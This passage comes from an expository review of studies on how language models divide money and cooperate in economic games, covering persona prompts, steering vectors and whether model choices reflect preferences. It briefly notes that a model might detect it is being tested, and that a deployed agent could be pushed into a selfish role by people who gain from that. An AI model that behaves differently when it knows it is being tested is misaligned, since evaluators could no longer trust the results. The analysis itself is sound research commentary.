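Horton had already shown that one-line instructions could change GPT-3's choices. Phelps and Russell wanted to know whether GPT-3.5 could work out how a character would play from a description alone, so their persona prompts did not mention payoffs. They wrote three prompts for each of five roles. One of the competitive prompts described a ruthless equities trader, one of the altruistic prompts a selfless philanthropist, one of the selfish prompts a cunning strategist and one of the cooperative prompts a diplomatic negotiator. Of the three control prompts, one described a helpful assistant, one described a participant in a psychology experiment and one described no character.

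So that the results would not depend on incidental details, Phelps and Russell also varied the use of capital letters, the partner's pronoun, the names and order of the options, and whether the model had to explain itself. They drew 30 random combinations of these details for each of the 15 prompts, which gave them 450 simulated participants. Each participant played every game three times at two temperatures on each of three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The averages were:

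| Role | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

In the dictator game, the roles mostly worked as intended. Participants in the selfish and competitive roles nearly always gave nothing, and those in the cooperative role gave much more than the control. The exception was the altruistic role, in which participants did not give significantly more than in the cooperative one. They typically gave exactly half, less than one would expect from a selfless philanthropist. This may be partly because the instructions told every participant that the object was to earn money for itself.

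The prisoner's dilemma lasted six rounds. Each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $7 and the cooperator got nothing. The model's partner was one of four simple programs. One always cooperated and another always defected. The other two played tit for tat, copying the model's previous move, but one opened by cooperating and the other by defecting.

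In the cooperative role, the model cooperated more with the tit-for-tat partner that opened by cooperating than with the one that opened by defecting, as intended. But it treated the tit-for-tat partner that opened by defecting about the same as a partner that always defected, although the two call for different strategies. Cooperating in all six rounds earns $25 against that tit-for-tat partner and nothing against the constant defector, while defecting in every round earns $18 against either.

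The other roles were less reliable. Phelps and Russell expected the altruistic role to cooperate with everyone, but only the newest version of GPT-3.5 came close, cooperating at least 75 percent of the time with every partner. In the two older versions, the altruistic role cooperated less with defectors. The selfish role was supposed to cooperate as little as possible, but it cooperated more than the competitive role. In the older versions, it also cooperated more with partners who cooperated. This may still fit the role, since a selfish player also benefits from cooperating with tit for tat. The competitive role cooperated little with any partner in two of the three versions. Of ten predictions, three clearly held, four held in part and three failed.

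Assigning a model a role can lead it to give up money. In a sample transcript that Phelps and Russell published, a model in a cooperative role played against a partner who always cooperated. It cooperated in all six rounds and earned $30, when defecting would have earned it $42. However, an experiment with roles mainly tests whether a model can act a part. The control role is the best guide to what GPT-3.5 did without an assigned role, and in it the model gave less than the human average of 28 percent. The cooperation rate for the control role is less certain, because the analysis left out about 15 percent of its dilemma games, in which the model refused or gave an invalid answer, compared with about 4 percent for the cooperative role.

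### Good scores without cooperation

In Phelps and Russell's study, the models' partners were programs with fixed rules. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play each other. They used five models that were already old when the paper was published: GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two earlier OpenAI models. The models played 1,224 games of ten rounds, and in each round two players each chose between two options. The games ranged from win-win games, which have an obvious best choice for both players, to variants of the prisoner's dilemma.

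A model's score was the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely for its benefit. GPT-4 had the best overall score, 0.85. It scored 0.99 in win-win games and 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family, but only 0.80 in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes, described below.

This score measures how many points a player earns, not how generous it is. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues studied most closely, each player earns 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player who achieved mutual cooperation in every round would therefore score 0.8, while one who exploited a cooperator in every round would score 1.

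GPT-4 did well mainly by defecting. When a simple program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It earned 90 points over those nine rounds and its partner earned nothing, whereas each would have earned 72 if GPT-4 had cooperated too. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds even when the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, so it had not simply failed to notice that the partner had changed. In game theory, a selfish player who knows which round is the last should always defect. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started to cooperate again, as people tend to do when told the same thing.

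The Battle of the Sexes is a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. If both choose football, one gets 10 points and the other 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. People who play the game repeatedly often learn to take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite when it played with a program that alternated between the two options. They made the same choice in only half of the rounds. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program 35. If they had taken turns, each would have earned 85.

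A selfish player would also have taken turns, so GPT-4's failure to do so is not evidence that it gave little weight to its partner's payoff. Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves. It seems to have had trouble acting on those predictions, because it coordinated better when the prompt asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This prompt also improved coordination with human players and made them more likely to think they were playing with another person.

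### Dividing money

The dictator game leaves less room for strategy. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, used a version of it to test ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, and most were small enough to run on a single graphics card. In this version of the game, the other player can reject the offer, but then the proposer keeps everything, so a selfish proposer should offer nothing, whatever it expects the other player to do.

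Most of the models offered close to half of the sum, well above the 28 percent that people give on average. Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. The size of the sum had almost no effect, but the model's role in the game sometimes made a large difference. Llama 4 Scout offered about 46 percent as the proposer but recommended offering about 1 percent when it advised the proposer.

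Cook and colleagues then estimated each model's aversion to inequality. They added random noise to Fehr and Schmidt's formula, so that a model usually picks the offer with the highest value but sometimes picks another, and picks worse offers less often. Their paper swaps Fehr and Schmidt's letters, but here, as in the original formula, alpha is the weight on being behind and beta is the weight on being ahead. The estimates of beta run from 1.5 for Microsoft's Phi 4 to 3.7 for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, except for Maverick's, which is 0.17. The estimates of alpha run from 1.1 to 3.3. Gemma 3 has no estimates because its offers never varied. For people, Cook and colleagues use averages of about 0.4 and 0.5 for the two weights, taken from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), and they conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

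The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. A beta above 1 implies that a model would destroy its own money to shrink its lead, but the game never gave the models a chance to do so. The offers also provide too little information to estimate beta precisely. They give two numbers, the rates at which offers become less common above and below an equal split, but the formula has three unknowns (alpha, beta and the amount of noise). For Phi 4, the published estimates are an alpha of 1.82, a beta of 1.48 and noise of 0.31. An alpha of 0.66, a beta of 0.99 and half the noise predict exactly the same offers. As with people, offers near one half show only that beta is above 0.5.

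Some models may also have misunderstood the game. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. That would be a good reason in the ultimatum game, but in this game Phi 4 would have kept the whole sum if the other player had rejected the offer. Even Gemma 3, which offered nothing, explained its choice as a bet that the other player would accept "something rather than nothing". A model's explanation need not reflect what produced its choice, but these two suggest that some of the fair offers came from mistaking this game for another.

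Cook and colleagues checked whether the models could follow the rules. In their "pie game", one player divides the sum and the other chooses which part to take, so both fair and selfish players should divide it equally. The models did, but a model that answers "half" to every question about dividing money would also pass this test.

Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the models' choices were hypothetical, and Charness and Rabin's hypothetical games seemed to overstate people's aversion to inequality.

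### Changing the choices

The same researchers tried three ways of changing what the models chose, starting with persona prompts. They had seven models play 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset, each with an age, a job, an education and a short life story, and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The choice of persona accounted for about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 percent in any other model's. One of the Mistral models, playing an accountant called Kathleen, still offered 45 percent but justified the offer in accounting terms.

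This is compatible with the large effects Phelps and Russell found. Their prompts described how a character treats other people, whereas a job and a home town are weak evidence of that. Gemma 3 did offer more with a persona than without one.

Cook and colleagues' second method, which they call masking, disguised the game by changing the story but keeping the payoffs. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000. The trader receives the discounted price if the buyer accepts and sells at the full market price if the buyer refuses. The discount corresponds to the gift in the original game. Offers generally fell as the story became more technical and the other party more anonymous, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions.

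The models' reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly because it stopped them from recalling research on the dictator game. But the disguise also changed the social situation. A person who shares a windfall with a stranger may see no reason to give a bank a discount, and we would not conclude that her generosity to the stranger was fake. The result shows that the models' generosity depends on the setting, as people's does.

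The third method changes the model itself. A language model represents a prompt internally as long lists of numbers. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, for example by telling the model it was "a rationally optimizing agent" or "a fair and equitable agent". They recorded the numbers for both prompts in each pair and subtracted one set from the other. The difference, computed over many pairs, is called a control vector. Adding this vector to the internal numbers while the model processes a new prompt should make the model more self-interested, and subtracting it should make the model fairer.

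For example, a model with only two internal numbers might have 3 and 5 after the self-interested prompt and 1 and 4 after the fair one. The control vector is the difference, 2 and 1. If a new prompt produces 2 and 6, adding half the vector changes them to 3 and 6.5, and the model continues from there. The researchers can choose how much of the vector to add, which gives them finer control than rewording a prompt.

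They built the vector from the currency game and then applied it to the ordinary dictator game. Adding more of it moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards one half. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 began to offer equal splits. The vector's effect in a second game suggests that it captures something more general than the answer to a particular question. It could still be something cruder than selfishness, such as a tendency to give low numbers, because the selfish answer in both games is close to zero. The technique was less dependable in a job-search task that tested patience, where it changed some models' choices and had no effect on others.

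### Bargaining with people and with other models

In the ultimatum game, an offer reflects both the proposer's generosity and what the proposer expects the other side to accept. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave this game to six models, including GPT-5 mini, the newest model in any of these studies. They varied the sum ($10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000), whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other side was a person or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times, without persona prompts, and separately asked each model for the lowest share it would accept.

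| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Numbers followed by B are model sizes in billions of parameters. The last column, which is not from the paper, applies Fehr and Schmidt's formula to each average as if it were a single responder's threshold, so it is only a rough guide. People offer about 40 percent on average, and Fehr and Schmidt's assumed distribution of alpha implies an average threshold of about 22 percent. Two models had higher thresholds than this and four had lower ones.

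Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns. In the first, offers come close to maximising the proposer's payoff, as GPT-5 mini's usually do. In the second, offers are near one half and resemble human choices. In the third, which they call altruistic, the model offers well over half. Most models switched between patterns when the sum or the players changed, so a model's average can be misleading. The larger Llama's average offer of 44 percent resembles human choices, but at the lowest stake it offered about 92 percent when it played for itself and recommended about 20 percent when it advised a person.

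Higher stakes made four of the models less generous. For each tenfold increase in the sum, the average offer fell by 5 percentage points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for the larger Llama and 13 for the smaller one. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change, and Gemma 3's rose.

Offers also depended on the opponent. When DeepSeek played for itself against another AI, it offered about 54 percent of the money when the stake was $10, but about 6 percent when it was $10,000. Against a person, it offered about half at every stake. In four of the six models, including DeepSeek, the stakes and the types of player together accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in offers. The models differ a lot from one another, but most are quite predictable within a fixed set-up.

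The name of the third pattern may be misleading, because models that made very generous offers often gave avoiding rejection as the reason. Mistral once recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to be more certain of getting something. An equal split would earn more than $1 on average if the other side accepted it more than one time in five, and people accept equal splits far more often than that. If the explanation reflects how Mistral chose, the offer was a poor attempt to earn money rather than generosity. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the cause is training on human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people like, but they did not test this.

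### What this means for claims about "AI"

The table below compares the main results for language models with those for humans. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, wordings and payoffs.

| Study | Models | Game | Result | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phelps and Russell | GPT-3.5, control role | Dictator game | 18% given | 28% given |
| Phelps and Russell | GPT-3.5, control role | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 56% cooperation | No matched group |
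| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4 | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Mostly defects, does not forgive | More forgiving when told that partners make mistakes (as was GPT-4) |
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4 | Battle of the Sexes | Insists on its own favourite | Often take turns |
| Cook and colleagues | Ten open-weight models | Dictator game | Most offer about half, Gemma 3 offers nothing | 28% given |
| Araujo and Uhlig | Six models | Ultimatum game, offers | 7.5% to 67.9% | About 40% |
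| Araujo and Uhlig | Six models | Ultimatum game, lowest acceptable share | 0.2% to 46.7% | About 22% (assumed) |

The models in this table differ so much that a single row could make AI look fairer than people or more selfish. In the ultimatum game, one of the six models offered less than a tenth of the sum and two offered more than 60 percent, yet the simple average of the six offers is 39.7 percent, almost exactly the human figure. Reporting only that average would hide these differences and suggest that AI bargains like people do.

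Models from the same developer can play differently. As proposers in the dictator game, Meta's Scout usually offered close to half, while Maverick, from the same model family, offered much less. A model's behavior in one game is also a poor guide to its behavior in another. Gemma 3 gave nothing in Cook and colleagues' dictator game, which suggests that it is selfish. In the ultimatum game, a selfish player should offer more to people, who often reject low offers, than to an AI that accepts almost anything. But Gemma 3 offered people about 24 percentage points less than it offered the AI.

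These studies tested too few models to show whether more capable models are more selfish, especially since the models also differ in their training. Some results suggest that they are. GPT-5 mini came closest to maximising its own payoff, GPT-4 defected persistently, and Maverick gave less than the smaller Scout. But the larger Llama in Araujo and Uhlig's study gave other AIs nearly everything when the stakes were low.

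A useful claim about what an AI chooses therefore has to name the model and its version, the game, and the role the model played. How AI agents treat people overall also depends on which models companies deploy. If four fifths of bargaining agents ran on GPT-5 mini and the rest on the small Llama, the average offer would be about 20 percent at the rates above. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 56 percent.

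## Whether these choices show preferences

Suppose a language model has 10 units to divide with a stranger and gives 5. To say that the model "prefers" an equal split can mean four different things.

The word "preference" can refer to the reward function that the model's developers wrote. A reward function scores a model's answers during training, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the people who rated the answers liked equal splits, the reward function gave those splits higher scores. But the model may have learned something slightly different from what the developers encouraged, such as giving whichever answer sounds modest. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against confusing the rewards used in training with the values of the trained model.

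"Prefers" can also describe a consistent pattern of choice, in which the model splits equally every time and its choices in other divisions fit the same ranking of outcomes. Economists call this revealed preference, and it does not specify what produces the pattern. Or the model may be playing a role, splitting equally because its prompt describes a fair-minded person who would do so. Finally, "prefers" can refer to an internal state that causes the choice, so that changing the state would change the split.

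A model trained with rewards for equal splits may still keep all 10 units when a prompt tells it to play a miser. A model may also split equally in a hundred differently worded games for unrelated reasons, so a consistent pattern of choices need not come from a single internal state. A role and an internal state can coincide, because a model needs some internal record of the role to play it.

### Whether giving costs the model anything

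Nobody paid the models in the previous section, so they lost nothing by giving, and their gifts may reveal little about their preferences. Johnson and Obradovich tried to give language models something to lose by paying OpenAI's models in tokens, the small pieces of text by which OpenAI measures and prices its service. A model could in effect earn more use of itself. Tokens are an incentive only if a model wants them, so the researchers first let each model choose its own payoff from a range, with nobody else affected. Only the most advanced model chose the maximum more than half the time. That model was also the most generous in the dictator game, where it gave other AI agents about as much as people give each other. It gave considerably less to the experimenter or to an anonymous charity, which suggests that it was not simply halving every sum.

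The model probably lost nothing by giving its tokens away, though. It doesn't run any less afterwards, and it starts its next conversation with no memory of what it earned. It may have chosen the largest payoff only because people in its training text usually take more money over less. The claim also became more cautious before publication. The 2023 preprint reported behaviour consistent with self-interest and altruism in an AI agent, while the 2025 journal version is titled *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models*.

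An agent with a task and limited computing time would have more at stake. Suppose an agent has 10 units of computing time and needs 7 to finish a report, and another agent asks for some. The first agent can give up to 3 units and still finish, so only its choice about whether to give a fourth is informative. If it gives 5, it can't finish the report, so it has given up its goal, whether or not it wants anything for itself. But the report probably belongs to a principal, so the test measures how the agent weighs others against the person it works for. The agent could also give too much by mistake if it hasn't worked out how much time the report needs.

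### Whether the choices fit one ranking

Consistency is easier to test than sacrifice because the test requires no payment. In *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen and colleagues tested a language model against the consistency axioms of revealed preference, which Andreoni and Miller had applied to people playing dictator games. Mazeika and colleagues cite this as one of several studies suggesting that models can choose rationally in small, constrained tasks, such as a few budget allocations.

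Passing such a test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Take the model that gives 5 of 10 units, and vary what each unit is worth to the recipient. At least three rules are compatible with the original equal split:

| Rule | Gift when each unit is worth 1 | Gift when each unit is worth 4 | Gift when each unit is worth ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give half of the units | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Make the payoffs equal | 5 | 2 | 8 |
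| Maximise the total payoff | Any amount | 10 | 0 |

All three rules pass the consistency test, even the first, which ignores what the gift is worth. Giving half every time is also what someone would do to maximise the product of the two payoffs. If each unit is worth 4 to the recipient, for example, giving half leaves payoffs of 5 and 20, with a product of 100, while equal payoffs of 8 and 8 have a product of 64. An economist can therefore assign a valid utility function to a model that halves whatever number it sees. The three rules do lead to different choices when the value of the gift varies, so the choices themselves are more informative than their consistency.

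Mazeika and colleagues tested consistency across a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose which of two they would prefer by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

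They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent. Larger models were also more decisive, and more consistent when the researchers changed how they presented a comparison.

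To turn these choices into utilities, the researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ ((average utility of x − average utility of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If an equal split has an average utility of 1, keeping everything has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the equal split with probability Φ(1), or 84 percent. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit all the choices. When the fit is good, one set of numbers summarises thousands of comparisons, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

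The conclusion goes further than the evidence in one respect, because the researchers relied mainly on stated preferences. They asked models which outcome they would prefer without giving them anything to divide. A model could consistently say it prefers equal splits and still keep all 10 units when it had the chance.

The format of the questions also makes indifference hard to identify. A model that always picks the first option would choose each outcome half the time once the researchers combined the results from both orders, so it would look indifferent even though it had not compared the outcomes. And because the models had to choose, a model that was indifferent could not say so.

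Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, are much more sceptical about measurements of this kind. They studied surveys that compare a model's values with those of different cultures, and tested three assumptions behind them: that the results reflect the model rather than the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations, and want researchers to check robustness systematically and deliberately look for ways their own results could fail.

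The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A model might always rank an equal split first when it has to answer "A" or "B", but always rank keeping everything first when it can write a paragraph. It would do very well in Mazeika and colleagues' test because it never produces a cycle within either format, but it would have no single ranking across the two. Low rates of cycles therefore show that a model's answers have structure under one procedure, and researchers still have to check whether that structure holds under another. Models did not divide money in either paper, so neither settles the matter for social preferences.

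### Whether the wording changes the answer

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of the dictator game changes how much models give. They wrote ten neutral versions of an instruction to divide $10 and gave each version ten times to each of eight models. Repeating every wording matters because a model that gives half in all 100 answers has the same average as one that gives everything under five wordings and nothing under the other five.

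They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a user's message. One of the eight prompts was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four came from commercial chatbots. In further tests they changed the amount of money and the unit, which could be a currency, litres of water or kilograms of rice.

Most models typically gave half, whatever the system prompt, the amount or the unit. Claude 3 Haiku was especially consistent. When the other models departed from an equal split, they mostly gave more than half, except Alibaba's Qwen, which was more likely to keep money for itself. Short system prompts made little difference except to Mixtral. The long prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made the models from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Meta much more generous, but Claude's long prompt had no significant effect.

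Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the least stable models. The share it kept varied greatly with small changes in the instruction, and it gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so concern for the recipient cannot justify the difference.

Other changes are harder to interpret. People give away a smaller share of larger sums, so a model that responds to the amount may be doing what people do, although Gemini became more generous as the sum grew. Somebody with only 10 litres of water may also have good reason to divide it differently from $10. A social preference should respond to facts that bear on the outcome and ignore the rest. A model that gives half under every condition ignores the relevant facts as well as the irrelevant ones, possibly because it halves whatever it is given.

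Some of the instability could also come from the way the researchers recorded the answers. Each model first replied freely and then converted its own reply into two numbers, the amount kept and the amount given. An error in that conversion would look like a change in the model's choice. The paper is also unclear about DeepSeek's model, which it lists both among those that a long system prompt made more generous and among those whose choices hardly changed in any setting.

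Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, studied how personas and the framing of the experiment change what language models give. Such experiments explore how far deliberate persuasion can shift a model's giving. Einwiller and colleagues instead measure how much giving shifts under neutral rewording, which ideally changes nothing relevant.

### What produces the choice inside the model

Even a stable choice could have many causes. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for them inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They told the model that it was either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker" and asked it to divide $100. The model gave away 49.1 percent when told it was generous, 22.1 percent when told it was selfish, and 46.4 percent when the prompt used neither word. The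 word "generous" therefore raised giving by less than 3 percentage points, while "selfish" lowered it by about 24.

These percentages come from the probabilities a model assigned to different amounts, not from averaging its choices over many games. Before a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The researchers took the ten most likely pieces, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged them, weighted by probability. If the model assigned 90 percent to giving $50 and 10 percent to giving nothing, they would record a gift of $45.

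Cook and colleagues' control vectors, described in the previous section, combine everything that differs between two prompts. Zhang and colleagues separated the difference into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features, chosen from more than eight million across the model's 32 layers. Each feature is a direction in the space of internal numbers, and researchers can often recognise what it stands for.

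To find the relevant features, the researchers took the difference between the internal numbers under the two prompts, much as Cook and colleagues had, and measured how far it points in the direction of each feature. Suppose there are only two internal numbers, and they differ by 2 and 1 between the prompts. A feature with the direction (1, 0) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and one with the direction (0.6, −0.8) scores 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the first contributes more to the contrast. The researchers repeated this for eight other pairs of prompts, with sums such as $20 and $128 or words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only the features that scored strongly, and with the same sign, for all nine pairs, and from these selected the 2,048 with the highest average scores, about one feature in 4,000.

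A feature can differ between generous and selfish prompts without affecting the choice. To test which features affect it, the researchers kept the generous prompt but gave selected features the values they had under the selfish prompt. They had sorted many of the features by whether they were more active on problems that require several steps of reasoning or on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Changing the 328 reasoning features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Changing the 327 quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and changing an equally large random selection of features from neither group lowered it by 0.6. Keeping the selfish prompt and using feature values from the generous one raised giving in a similar way.

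The researchers then combined the features in the two groups into a single vector and added it to the model's internal numbers under the neutral prompt. Adding it moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The vector also changed behaviour in other games. In the trust game, an investor sends part of a sum to another player, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the other player may return some. Llama sent 16.4 percent of the sum without the vector, 43.2 percent when the researchers added it and 2.8 percent when they subtracted it.

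This is the most direct evidence so far that a particular internal state can change how much a model gives. It is less clear what the state represents. In the ultimatum game, adding the vector raised the lowest offer the model would accept. A responder who cared more about the proposer's payoff would accept lower offers, so the vector seems closer to a preference for equal division than to altruism. It could also represent something simpler, such as words that are close to the answers themselves. Among the features Zhang and colleagues linked to strategy, two thirds promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal", and the rest promoted words such as "split" and "equal".

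Zhang and colleagues tested whether the vector changes numbers in general by applying it to three reasoning puzzles, including one about the price of a bat and a ball. The answers barely changed. But none of the puzzles involves dividing a sum, so the check cannot rule out that the vector just makes the model answer "about half" whenever there is something to share. A better test is to give the model 100 units, each worth 1 to the model and 4 to the recipient, because equal payoffs then require a gift of only 20. The researchers also ran this version, and the vector again raised gifts. Any increase above 20 would make the payoffs less equal, which would fit generosity or a pull towards half better than a concern for equal payoffs.

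The experiment shows that changing these features is enough to change the gift, but they may not fully explain why the model gives nearly half when nobody interferes. The researchers acknowledge that they may have found only part of the process.

### The role-play objection

A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still deny that the model has a preference. A language model can write lines for a selfish character as easily as for a generous one, and its later training only makes one character, the helpful assistant, its default. On this view, the model splits 10 units equally because a helpful assistant would, and leaving the persona out of the prompt still tests that default character rather than revealing the model's own preference.

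The objection is powerful because a role can pass every test above. A character who values tokens will choose more of them over fewer. A well-drawn character also chooses consistently and keeps the same preferences when the currency changes. The model must represent the character somehow, so researchers who compare its internal numbers under "generous" and "selfish" prompts should expect to find features that affect the choice. Those features may be the ones the model uses to follow an instruction about character. The sceptic argues that if changing one word in the prompt can replace a preference, that preference always belonged to the character.

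Models can take on more detailed preferences almost as easily. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tried to reproduce the human choices in six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games with GPT-4o. People were fairly evenly divided in most of these games, while GPT-4o without a persona strongly favoured one option in nearly all of them. Manning and Horton then created three agents from the same model, each with a prompt that rated from 1 to 10 how much the agent cared about the combined payoff, its own payoff and inequality. A search program tried 20 sets of ratings and kept the set closest to the human choices.

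The table shows the average gap between the share of people who chose a given option and the share of model answers that gave that option. A gap of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is the largest possible gap.

| Games | GPT-4o without a persona | The three fitted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games used for fitting | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Twenty two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Twenty two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 |
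| Eight new three-player games | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Nine numbers in a prompt were thus enough to halve the gap in the original games. These numbers do not describe very plausible people, since one agent had the maximum rating for both self-interest and dislike of inequality, and another had low ratings for everything. The numbers worked because the mixture of agents produced roughly the right choices and the model played all three roles without difficulty.

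Still, there are limits to how far a prompt changes a model's choices. The fitted agents' choices still differed from people's, and in the new three-player games they were only about a fifth closer than those of GPT-4o without a persona. When Manning and Horton instead gave the agents ratings for love of a television comedy, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim, no combination of ratings brought the choices closer to those of people in the original games. A role changes a model's social preferences mainly when it is relevant to them. Otherwise, the model tends to keep its default preferences, as the near-equal splits under most of Einwiller and colleagues' system prompts also suggest.

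The main reply to the sceptic is that a disposition can matter whatever its nature. Suppose a company uses a model to settle small disputes with customers, and the model reliably splits the disputed sum equally. In a $10 dispute, the customer gets $5 whether the model cares about her, plays a character who would, or has only learned to halve numbers. The pattern of choice is what matters to her and to anyone who wants to know how such agents will affect people.

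The reply depends heavily on the word "reliably". Suppose the company's agent gives what Llama gave in each role, and something pushes it from the generous role into the selfish one in one conversation out of twenty. Its average gift would fall only from 49.1 to about 47.8 percent, and the company might never notice, but one customer in twenty would get less than half of what the others get. Researchers therefore need to test a model under the prompts it will receive in use, including those from people who would gain by changing its role.

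Anyone who wants to change the model's disposition, or predict it in a new situation, also needs to know what produces it. If the equal split comes from a role, the company can change it by editing the prompt, and perhaps a customer can too. If it comes from training, it may persist after the prompt is edited. If the model is merely halving numbers, it will judge poorly when one side of a dispute deserves more than half. The reply does not show that the model is kind, but social preferences are worth measuring even without evidence of kindness.

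### Whether the model knows the game

The reply also depends on choices in an experiment resembling choices in use, which may not hold for famous games. Researchers have written about the dictator game for decades, and models have probably been trained on much of that writing. Given a prompt about two strangers and $10, a model may draw on reports of what people did in such experiments, or on what commentators thought fair, but have no comparable text to draw on when it settles a real dispute. Most offers fell when Cook and colleagues disguised the games, which gives some reason to suspect this.

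Simple copying of published results does not explain the models' choices. A model that repeated the human average would give 28 percent, but most of the models in this section and the previous one gave closer to half. Manning and Horton also found that GPT-4o without a persona was further from people's choices in the six original dictator games (0.42), whose results Charness and Rabin published in 2002, than in the eight new games (0.26), whose results it could not have read. The games differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Models may still have learned from the same literature that half is the fair answer, which would be a subtler kind of recall.

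No experiment with an existing model can rule out recall completely. Manning and Horton note that this would require test data that nobody had used in building the model, which they consider impossible to arrange in practice. Their alternative is to make recall implausible. They started from a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 20 shekels for requesting exactly one less than the other player. By varying the range of numbers, the bonus and other rules, they defined 883,320 games, most of which had surely never appeared in any text. They drew 1,500 of these at random and recruited 4,500 people to play them.

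For these games, the researchers gave GPT-4o prompts that told it how many steps ahead to think. They fitted the mix of prompts to the choices of fewer than 200 people in the original game. In the average new game, the resulting agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without such prompts. Recall of published results can hardly explain this improvement. The games tested strategic reasoning, so they provide no evidence about generosity, but researchers could use the same method to study generosity.

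A model that gives 5 of 10 units could be tested on thousands of other divisions, with odd sums, unfamiliar goods, and gifts worth more or less to the recipient than to the giver. If it had learned only that half is fair, it would keep giving half of the units even when this left the recipient with four times as much value as the giver, whereas a model that put weight on the payoffs would change its gift as they changed. A separate problem is that a model could still detect that it is being tested, even in unfamiliar games.

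## Separating preferences from beliefs, planning and error

Suppose an AI agent plays several rounds of a public goods game with one partner. Each token it contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.6 tokens and raises the partner's by 0.8. The agent contributes, and we want to know how much weight it gives to the partner's payoff.

If the agent considers only the current round, and gives the partner's payoff a weight of w and its own payoff the remaining 1 − w, contributing a token is worth

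0.8 × w − 0.6 × (1 − w) = 1.4 × w − 0.6

This is positive when w is above 0.43, so the agent must give the partner's payoff nearly as much weight as its own.

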